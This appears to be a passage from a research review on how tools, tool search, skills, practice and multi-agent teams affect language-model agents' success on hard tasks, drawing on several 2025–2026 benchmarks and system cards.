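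Zhou and colleagues also tested the models on three jobs with real robots: clearing a desk, using a balance scale and copying a structure made of blocks. Each model had ten attempts at each job. Without tools, none of them succeeded. With tools, the four commercial models each succeeded in 20 to 23 of their 30 attempts and the four open models in 15 to 19, so the stronger models gained more.

### Why both patterns occur

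A simple model helps explain these results. Suppose an agent depends on a tool for the main part of a task. The tool gives a good result with probability t, the agent uses it properly with probability u, and the task fails if either goes wrong. If a is the agent's accuracy without the tool, then

gain = u × t − a.

A stronger model usually has a higher u, which increases the gain, and a higher a, which reduces it. Which effect is larger depends on what the tool does.

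If the tool provides data or physical control that the model can't get otherwise, a stays near zero however good the model is. The gain then grows as the model gets better at using the tool. The results on real robots fit this account, and so do those on the energy tasks, where GPT-5.2 gained 23 points and GPT-5-mini gained 7.

AutomationBench, a test of office work in a simulated company, is an even clearer case. The agent has to find and call the interfaces of up to 47 business apps, and it passes only if it leaves the right records in them. An agent without access to the apps would score about zero, so nearly the whole score comes from access. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists scores of 41.4% for that model and 18.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

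If the tool replaces reasoning instead, a rises as models improve and the gain shrinks. In the Game of 24, players use arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. Switching from OctoTools to OpenTools raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 77% to 99%, but GPT-5-mini scored 100% with either tool collection. Once a model is more accurate than the tool, relying on the tool makes the model less accurate. WALT's tools also fit this pattern, since they packaged browsing that GPT-5 could do itself.

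Exact methods, such as a maze-solving program, helped the stronger model less, but the gain was still substantial. On AlgoPuzzleVQA, a set of visual puzzles that such programs can help solve, OpenTools scored 37 points more than OctoTools with GPT-4o-mini and 14 points more with GPT-5-mini.

Other results fit less well. Hybrid-Agent's tools mostly reach the same websites as the browser, yet they raised GPT-5's score by 13 points, probably because a direct request for a record fails less often than a long series of clicks. On SciAgentBench, Claude Sonnet 4 gained far more than the weaker GPT-4o, as we would expect if stronger models use tools better. But GPT-5 gained less than Claude, perhaps because it had less room to improve.

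The type of tool also doesn't settle whether the gain will last, because a later model may easily write a method that an earlier one couldn't. In *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol excelled at reproducing published biological AI tools. This suggests that domain tools based on published methods will become easier to replace. However, rebuilding a published tool is easier than inventing one, and doing it during every task could be slow and expensive.

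Access to data should stay useful for longer, because even a very capable model can't work out what a record contains by reasoning. But if the data are public, a model that gets better at browsing may no longer need a special tool to find them.

### Scores from September 2026

Most of the models in these studies are well behind the leading ones of late 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, has more recent comparisons, though all of them use general tools. The table shows scores with and without tools for Fable 5.1 and two earlier models.

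| Test | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 56.6 → 63.6 | 57.8 → 63.8 | 60.9 → 65.0 |
| Chartography | 29.6 → 83.0 | 36.6 → 84.2 | 42.6 → 86.2 |
| BenchCAD | 36.6 → 82.1 | 37.6 → 67.5 | 43.7 → 84.3 |
| GDP.pdf | 83.4 → 85.5 | 82.7 → 87.1 | 85.4 → 85.1 |

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions that are difficult even for specialists. Web search, a page reader and code execution added 7.0 points to Opus 5's score but only 4.1 to Fable 5.1's. These modest gains aren't surprising, because the questions are meant to be hard to answer with a quick web search.

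On Chartography, where the model reads values from specialised charts, the tools added more than 40 points even for Fable 5.1, the strongest of the three models tested. They let the model crop the image and analyse it with code, so it could measure a curve instead of estimating its position by eye. Fable 5.1 gained 10 points less than Opus 5 but had less room to improve, and all three models gained about three quarters of the available headroom.

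In BenchCAD, the model looks at pictures of an industrial part and writes a program that recreates it. The score measures how much the recreated shape overlaps the original. With tools, the model can run its program, look at the result and correct it. Opus 5 and Fable 5 scored nearly the same without tools, but with them Opus 5 gained 45.5 points and Fable 5 gained 29.9. Models with similar scores without tools can therefore differ a lot in how well they use tools.

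The tools made little difference on GDP.pdf, a set of questions about professional documents. The model received the documents with or without the tools, so the tools added no new data, and its scores were already high. Anthropic also tested Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions, on 49 research-level mathematics problems. It got 91.3% right without tools and 93.9% with them. The gain was small, but the high score without tools left little room for a larger one.

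Newer models aren't always better at using tools. On Toolathlon, which has 108 tasks and more than 600 tools for 32 applications, Fable 5.1 completed 77.8% of tasks, while Opus 5 completed 80.6% and the older Opus 4.8 79.9%. Safety filters ended a few of Fable 5.1's runs, but this lowered its score by only about one point.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reports how much domain tools, such as a reaction predictor or a market database, would add to Mythos 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 69.2% on its organic chemistry test with a command shell and installed software packages, but gives no score without them. It ran its protein design tests only without tools. OpenAI gives GPT-6 Astra's score on Humanity's Last Exam only with tools, and reports a single score for each of its biology and medicinal chemistry tests.

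The closest thing to such a test is OpenVLHarness, a study of agents that look at images. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model in the study, gained almost as much from the tools as the other models did, but the study doesn't separate the effect of its specialised tools from that of web search and code.

Agents with only general tools are improving quickly at specialised work. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 scientific research tasks that an agent does through a command line. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 scored 24.7% and Fable 5.1 scored 52.6%. OpenAI reports 22.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 64.6% for GPT-6 Astra. A domain tool now has to improve on a much higher baseline than a few months earlier, although the two newer agents still fail between a third and a half of the tasks.

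The gains that Akinpelu and colleagues measured on energy tasks might therefore be smaller with Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra, or larger if these models make better use of the market data. A fairly cheap test would be to give both models web search and code and run them on the same 30 tasks, first without the domain tools and then with them.

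## What can be recovered on hard tasks without retraining

Developers who can't train a model or wait for a stronger one can change the software around it. They can help the agent find the right tools, decide when to call them, follow a written procedure, or share the work with other agents. If agents fail hard tasks mainly because they use tools badly, these changes should recover much of the lost accuracy.

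### Finding the right tool among 18,000

*TheMCPCompany* (Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues, 2025) measured how much accuracy an agent loses when it has to find its own tools. The researchers added Microsoft's cloud platform Azure to the simulated software firm from The Agent Company and built MCP tools for everything these systems can do. This produced 18,505 tools, far too many for a model to read all their descriptions at once.

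The agent therefore starts with only two tools for reaching the rest. One searches the collection, and the other calls any tool that the search has found. The search uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a vector (a long list of numbers) so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. If q is the vector for the agent's search phrase and d the vector for a tool's description, then

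similarity = (q · d) / (|q| |d|).

The similarity is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The software returns the descriptions of the tools with the highest scores.

Searching again at each step works much better than searching once with the task description, which may not mention every kind of tool needed. Backing up a storage account, for example, may require a tool for assigning roles. When Esfandiarpoor and colleagues used the task description as the search phrase, the top 20 results contained only 16.2% of the tools needed. GPT-4.1 found 44.9% by writing its own search phrases, although it retrieved fewer than 14 tools per task. Agents also used the tool descriptions they found to decide what to search for next. One agent found a tool for sending a message, saw that it required a username, and searched for a tool to look it up.

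The table shows the scores on 175 tasks in the simulated firm. Half of each score is for reaching checkpoints and half for completing the whole task.

| Model | Browser | Tools the agent has to find | Exactly the right tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50.2 | 52.3 | 54.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.1 | 48.8 | 56.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 41.2 | 48.7 | 57.3 |
| o3 | 30.5 | 45.4 | 50.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.7 | 37.1 | 46.8 |
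| GPT-5-mini | 33.4 | 32.1 | 49.3 |
| Average | 38.7 | 44.1 | 52.5 |

With an oracle tool set, meaning exactly the tools the task needs, the average score was 13.79 points higher than with a browser. When the agents had to find the tools themselves, the gain was only 5.39 points, 8.4 points less. The average share of tasks completed in full rose similarly, from 29.5% with a browser to 34.8% when the agents had to find the tools and 42.6% with the oracle set.

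All the agents could also run Python and shell commands, so the comparison is between domain tools and a browser. The browser was weak and returned only text. On the original version of these tasks, Soni and colleagues raised completion by almost 5 points with screenshots and other general tools. A better browser might therefore have done as well as the tools that agents had to find for themselves.

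Having to find the tools themselves lowered some models' scores much more than others'. GPT-5 lost 2 points, while GPT-5-mini lost 17 and ended up slightly below its score with a browser. Differences in how many of the listed tools each model found don't fully explain this. Opus 4.1 found 69.7% of them and GPT-5 found 58.7%, yet Opus lost almost 9 points. Several tools can often do the same job, so an agent can miss the listed one and still succeed.

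Esfandiarpoor and colleagues also examined tasks that GPT-4.1 completed with the oracle set but failed when it had to search. In a third of these failures, the agent found a tool that looked relevant and departed from its instructions in order to use it. For example, when asked to send someone a direct message, it posted in a channel and tagged the person. In half of the failures, it found the right tools but did the task carelessly, for example by deleting only some of the projects it was asked to delete. The researchers suspect that the extra text and decisions involved in searching make the model worse at following instructions.

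Even perfect tool choice would prevent only a small share of the failures. On average, agents that had to search for tools failed 65% of the tasks, and those given the oracle set failed 57%, a reduction of about an eighth. For GPT-5, the reduction was only about 4%. These figures may overstate the benefit of better tool choice, because a short list of the right tools also gives the agent a hint about how to solve the task.

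The Azure tasks were much harder. Ten require one specific action, such as deleting a virtual machine, and GPT-5, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 each completed nine. Another seven require work across several linked services, such as repairing a broken web application, and no model completed more than one. The agents made mistakes that better search wouldn't fix. They often assumed the fault was in the access permissions, a common cause, and didn't check whether their repair had worked. If they had used up their quota in one region, they didn't try another.

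### Deciding when to call

Sun and colleagues developed Probe&Prefill, a method to reduce unnecessary tool calls. It uses the model's hidden state, the numbers the model computes as it reads a task, before it writes anything.

They first ran the model without tools on 900 practice tasks and labelled each task it failed as needing a tool. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to predict these labels from the model's hidden state. Given one new task that needs a tool and one that doesn't, the classifier scores the one that needs a tool higher 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model.

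For each new task, the software uses the classifier's prediction to write the first sentence of the model's reply, either "I need to use a tool for this question" or a statement that the model can solve the task directly. The model then continues the reply. Developers can adjust how confident the classifier must be before it recommends a tool.

Across the six models, this cut tool calls by 38% but lowered accuracy by 1.7%. On a separate test with web search, it cut calls by up to 56% with no loss of accuracy. The method trains only the classifier, which takes seconds on an ordinary processor, and leaves the language model's weights unchanged. However, the developer needs access to the hidden state, which companies don't usually provide for commercial models.

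Simpler methods did worse. Telling Qwen3-4B that tools were expensive and to use them sparingly also discouraged calls that it needed. Accuracy fell by 17 points on easy tasks and 42 on hard ones for each call per task that this avoided. Asking a model to reason first about whether it needed a tool had helped Qwen3-1.7B with chains of calls, but it reduced Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on single-step tasks from 79.5% to 31.2%. Llama wrote that it was going to call a tool and then never made a valid call.

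Probe&Prefill saves time and money but doesn't recover accuracy on hard tasks. Unnecessary tool calls did little harm on this benchmark, so there was little accuracy to recover. The G-STEP gate did recover some accuracy on arithmetic.

### Written procedures

An agent can have the right tools but lack a specialist's knowledge of how to do the job. Developers can supply this knowledge as a skill, a folder of instructions for a type of task that the agent opens when needed. The folder can also contain scripts, templates and reference documents.

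*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and agent software on 87 tasks in fields such as science, finance and cybersecurity. Each agent worked through a command line, first without skills and then with a set of skills chosen for the task. A specialist would need at least an hour for 81 of the tasks and more than four hours for 28, so the results mostly concern long tasks.

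Skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain of 16.6 points. All 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points. On average, skills fixed about a quarter of the failures. That is roughly twice the share that perfect tool choice fixed in TheMCPCompany, although the tasks and models differed.

Some of this gain comes from scripts rather than instructions. In the ten tasks with the largest gains, the useful parts of the skills included scripts with well-chosen settings, which are small domain tools. Other useful parts named the right data source or explained the file format that the automatic checker required. Li and colleagues rejected skills that gave away the answer to a particular task. But they also rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, so the average gain is probably larger than developers should expect.

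The gain from skills was largest in natural science, at 28.8 points, compared with 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics. Li and colleagues think models already know more of the procedures in the fields where skills helped less. We would expect this pattern if skills supply missing knowledge.

The gain from skills also depends on the software that runs the model. Claude Opus 4.7 scored about the same without skills in Claude Code and OpenHands, at 43.0% and 42.1%. With skills, it reached 61.2% in Claude Code and 53.1% in OpenHands. The same written advice therefore added about 7 points more in Claude Code than in OpenHands.

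Li and colleagues asked three agents to write their own skills before starting a task and then use only those. All three scored 8 to 12 points lower than with no skills. Sometimes an agent never opened the skills it had written, and sometimes it had confidently written wrong advice. Writing the skills also took effort away from the task. But in Live-SWE-agent, agents benefited from tools they made while working, perhaps because they had already seen the problem that the tool had to solve.

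Shorter skills seemed to work better. Tasks with compact skills gained 19.0 points and those with standard-length skills gained 21.5, while those with the most comprehensive documentation gained only 0.7. But the groups contained different tasks, and those with long documentation may have been harder to help with.

Skills lowered the score on 13 of the 87 tasks, usually by prescribing an overly elaborate method or replacing a better one. The largest drop was 7.4 points, or four runs out of 54, so some of these losses could be chance.

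In practice, an agent also has to pick a skill from whatever its user has installed. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) notes that almost all the evidence comes from skills that someone has picked for the task, and proposes a test comparing these with skills the agent picks from a library. Agents in TheMCPCompany did worse when they had to find their own tools, so some of the gain from skills could disappear when the agent has to pick them.

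### Practice with unfamiliar tools

An agent can also learn about its tools by practising, without changing its weights. *SciToolAgent-Evo* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with about 500 existing tools for biology, chemistry and materials science. The agent starts with full descriptions of half the tools and has to discover the rest, which have only minimal descriptions. It doesn't build new tools.

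The agent first practises on 539 tasks. When it fails one, it tries three more times with more randomness in its choices. If one of these attempts succeeds, the agent compares it with the failure and saves a short rule about which tool to choose. It also saves sequences of tools that worked. By the end of practice with GPT-5.4-mini, it had 268 saved sequences and had added 76 of the unfamiliar tools to its collection.

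Tang and colleagues then tested the agent on 361 new tasks at four levels of difficulty. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with GPT-5.4-mini, next to the best of six other methods at each level.

| Tools needed | SciToolAgent-Evo | Best other method | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 83.5 | 76.2 | 7.3 |
| 2 to 4 | 75.3 | 64.6 | 10.7 |
| 3 to 6 | 56.3 | 36.1 | 20.2 |
| 5 to 10 | 32.9 | 25.4 | 7.5 |

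The lead grows and then shrinks, as in the simple model of long tasks, where a better agent gains most on tasks of medium length. The lead followed a similar pattern with Gemini 3 Flash. The hardest level has only 76 tasks, so the lead there could be due to chance. On SciToolEval, an earlier benchmark with two levels, the lead with GPT-5.4-mini was 2 points on tasks that need one tool and 8 points on tasks that need several. With Gemini 3 Flash, the agent was 1 point behind on the single-tool tasks and almost 4 points ahead on the others.

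The other methods, which included the ReAct loop and an earlier agent called SciToolAgent, had the same split of familiar and unfamiliar tools and could search the unfamiliar half, so the lead doesn't come from access to more tools. Tang and colleagues describe no practice phase for the other methods, and practice seems to account for their agent's whole lead. The agent chose the right tools 67.2% of the time with practice and 52.4% without it, compared with 54.4% for ordinary step-by-step planning.

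This is good evidence that experience can improve tool choice on tasks that need several tools, but GPT-5.1 wrote both the practice and the test questions from the same collection of tools. A developer would need a similar set of realistic tasks with known answers, and could expect less benefit if the agent's real work differed from its practice.

### Dividing the work among agents

Some developers split a hard task among several agents, each with its own instructions and sometimes its own tools. A specialist agent then has fewer tools to choose from and less text to read. But the agents have to pass information to each other, and some of it can get lost.

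*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks. Single agents and teams had the same tools and the same total number of steps, so the study tests the effect of dividing the work, not the tools. The table shows average success rates for a single agent and for a centralised team, in which one agent assigns work to the others and combines their results.

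| Benchmark | Single agent | Centralised team | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% | +28.2 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.1 |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 62.1% | −0.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | 50.6% | −1.6 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 27.8% | −6.6 |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 28.2% | −28.6 |

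Financial analysis suits a team of agents because its parts are largely independent. One agent can read the news about a merger while another reads the company's filings and a third examines its operations. A single agent has to do these tasks one at a time and runs out of steps before it has covered them in enough depth.

In PlanCraft, the agent makes objects from raw materials, and each step depends on the one before. A single agent can look up the recipe, move the materials into place and craft the object in three turns. A team assigned one agent to find the recipe and another to check an inventory that all of them could already see. It used much of its budget on messages about work that didn't need dividing. Every kind of team did worse than a single agent, and the team whose members couldn't communicate did worst, scoring 17.0%.

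Adding agents changed the success rate by a relative −0.3% on average across all the teams and benchmarks, so it is not a general remedy for hard tasks. Kim and colleagues suggest that extra agents tend to hurt once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This threshold is only a rough guide, because there were exceptions on both sides of it. A centralised team did worse than the single agent on Terminal-Bench, where the single agent was well below 45%, and a team whose members discussed the task as equals gained 3.5 points on WorkBench, where the single agent was well above it.

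They also conclude that teams become less efficient when there are many tools, because each agent has a smaller budget for learning to use them. Yet the centralised team lost less than a point on WorkBench, which has 16 tools, the most of the six benchmarks. The loss from handovers seems to depend more on whether the steps rely on each other than on the number of tools.

Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends that developers start with the simplest arrangement that could work. The common failures listed in Anthropic's workshop description, *Compose multi-agent systems with Skills and MCP* (2026), include dropped handovers, overloading an agent with text, and using several agents when one would do.

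This risk arises in Claude Code when an agent delegates work to subagents. According to Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, each subagent starts without the conversation history. This keeps its context short, but the main agent has to pass on every detail that matters. If it requests "Houston prices" without specifying the hub, the subagent can return accurate prices for the load zone instead. Written skills and tool search avoid this risk because one agent keeps the context for the whole task.

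### What training adds

Training gives some idea of how much is left to recover. Shen and colleagues trained two small models to use the tools in SciAgentGym, with a method they call SciForge. They built a graph that linked two tools whenever one's output could serve as an input to the other. They picked chains of tools from the graph, ran them, and had a language model write a question that each chain would answer. The questions didn't reveal the intermediate results. Some examples included a failed call followed by a corrected one, so the models could learn to recover from errors.

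The table shows the percentage of SciAgentBench tasks that each model completed with tools, before and after training on 11,074 examples.

| Tasks | 8-billion-parameter model | 4-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 steps | 44.4 → 45.5 | 48.8 → 46.5 |
| 4 to 7 steps | 25.2 → 30.5 | 16.5 → 24.3 |
| 8 or more steps | 7.0 → 20.3 | 8.3 → 14.5 |
| All | 23.4 → 30.1 | 19.7 → 25.2 |

Training made almost no difference on the shortest tasks but nearly tripled the larger model's success rate on the longest ones. That 13-point rise has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The trained model matched Claude Sonnet 4 on the longest tasks but still failed four out of five of them.

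Better use of tools accounted for only part of the larger model's improvement. Its score without tools also rose, from 18.4% to 23.3%, while its gain from tools grew only from 5.0 to 6.8 points. Much of what it learned was apparently science or reasoning that it could use with or without tools. Nearly all of the smaller model's improvement was in tool use. Its score without tools hardly changed, from 17.0% to 17.4%, while its gain from tools grew from 2.7 to 7.8 points.

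The scores may also be slightly inflated, because Shen and colleagues report the best version of each model from several training runs. The training examples and the test used the same collection of tools, so a model might do worse with tools it had never seen.

The results depended heavily on what the model was trained on. When Shen and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model on general tools such as web search and calendars, its score fell from 23.4% to 18.5%. Training on scientific tools without examples of error recovery raised the score from 23.4% to 26.6%, about half of the full improvement. Training on physics tools alone raised the chemistry score from 28.6% to 31.5%, which suggests that some of the skill carries over between fields, although a 3-point difference could be chance.

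### Whether use is the limit

The training results support the view that agents are limited by how they use tools. Agents in SciAgentBench don't have to find their tools, and the tools were the same before and after training, yet the models completed many more long tasks after it. The results with oracle tool sets also support this view, because agents with exactly the right tools still failed more than half of the tasks in the simulated firm.

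But an agent with the right tools can fail for reasons other than not knowing how to use them. An agent that deletes only some of the projects it was told to delete has called the tool correctly but not finished the job. An agent that succeeds once a skill specifies the right data source was missing a fact, which fits better with the view that domain tools supply what the model lacks. Skills produced the largest average gain without retraining, and they provide both knowledge and help with using tools.

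Some of the shortfall comes from orchestration, and developers can recover part of it without retraining the model. The amount varies by model. GPT-5 had little to gain from better tool choice, while GPT-5-mini gained 17 points from it. The strong version of the third view, that agents already have what they need and only use it badly, is therefore too simple.

SciAgentBench could provide a more direct test because each task comes with an expert's sequence of tool calls. Researchers could give an agent the tool names in the right order, then add the correct arguments, and measure its success on the longest tasks each time. If the order alone produced a large gain, better planning software could probably recover much of the loss. If the agent still failed with the correct arguments, the problem would have to be in how it interprets the results or reasons from them.
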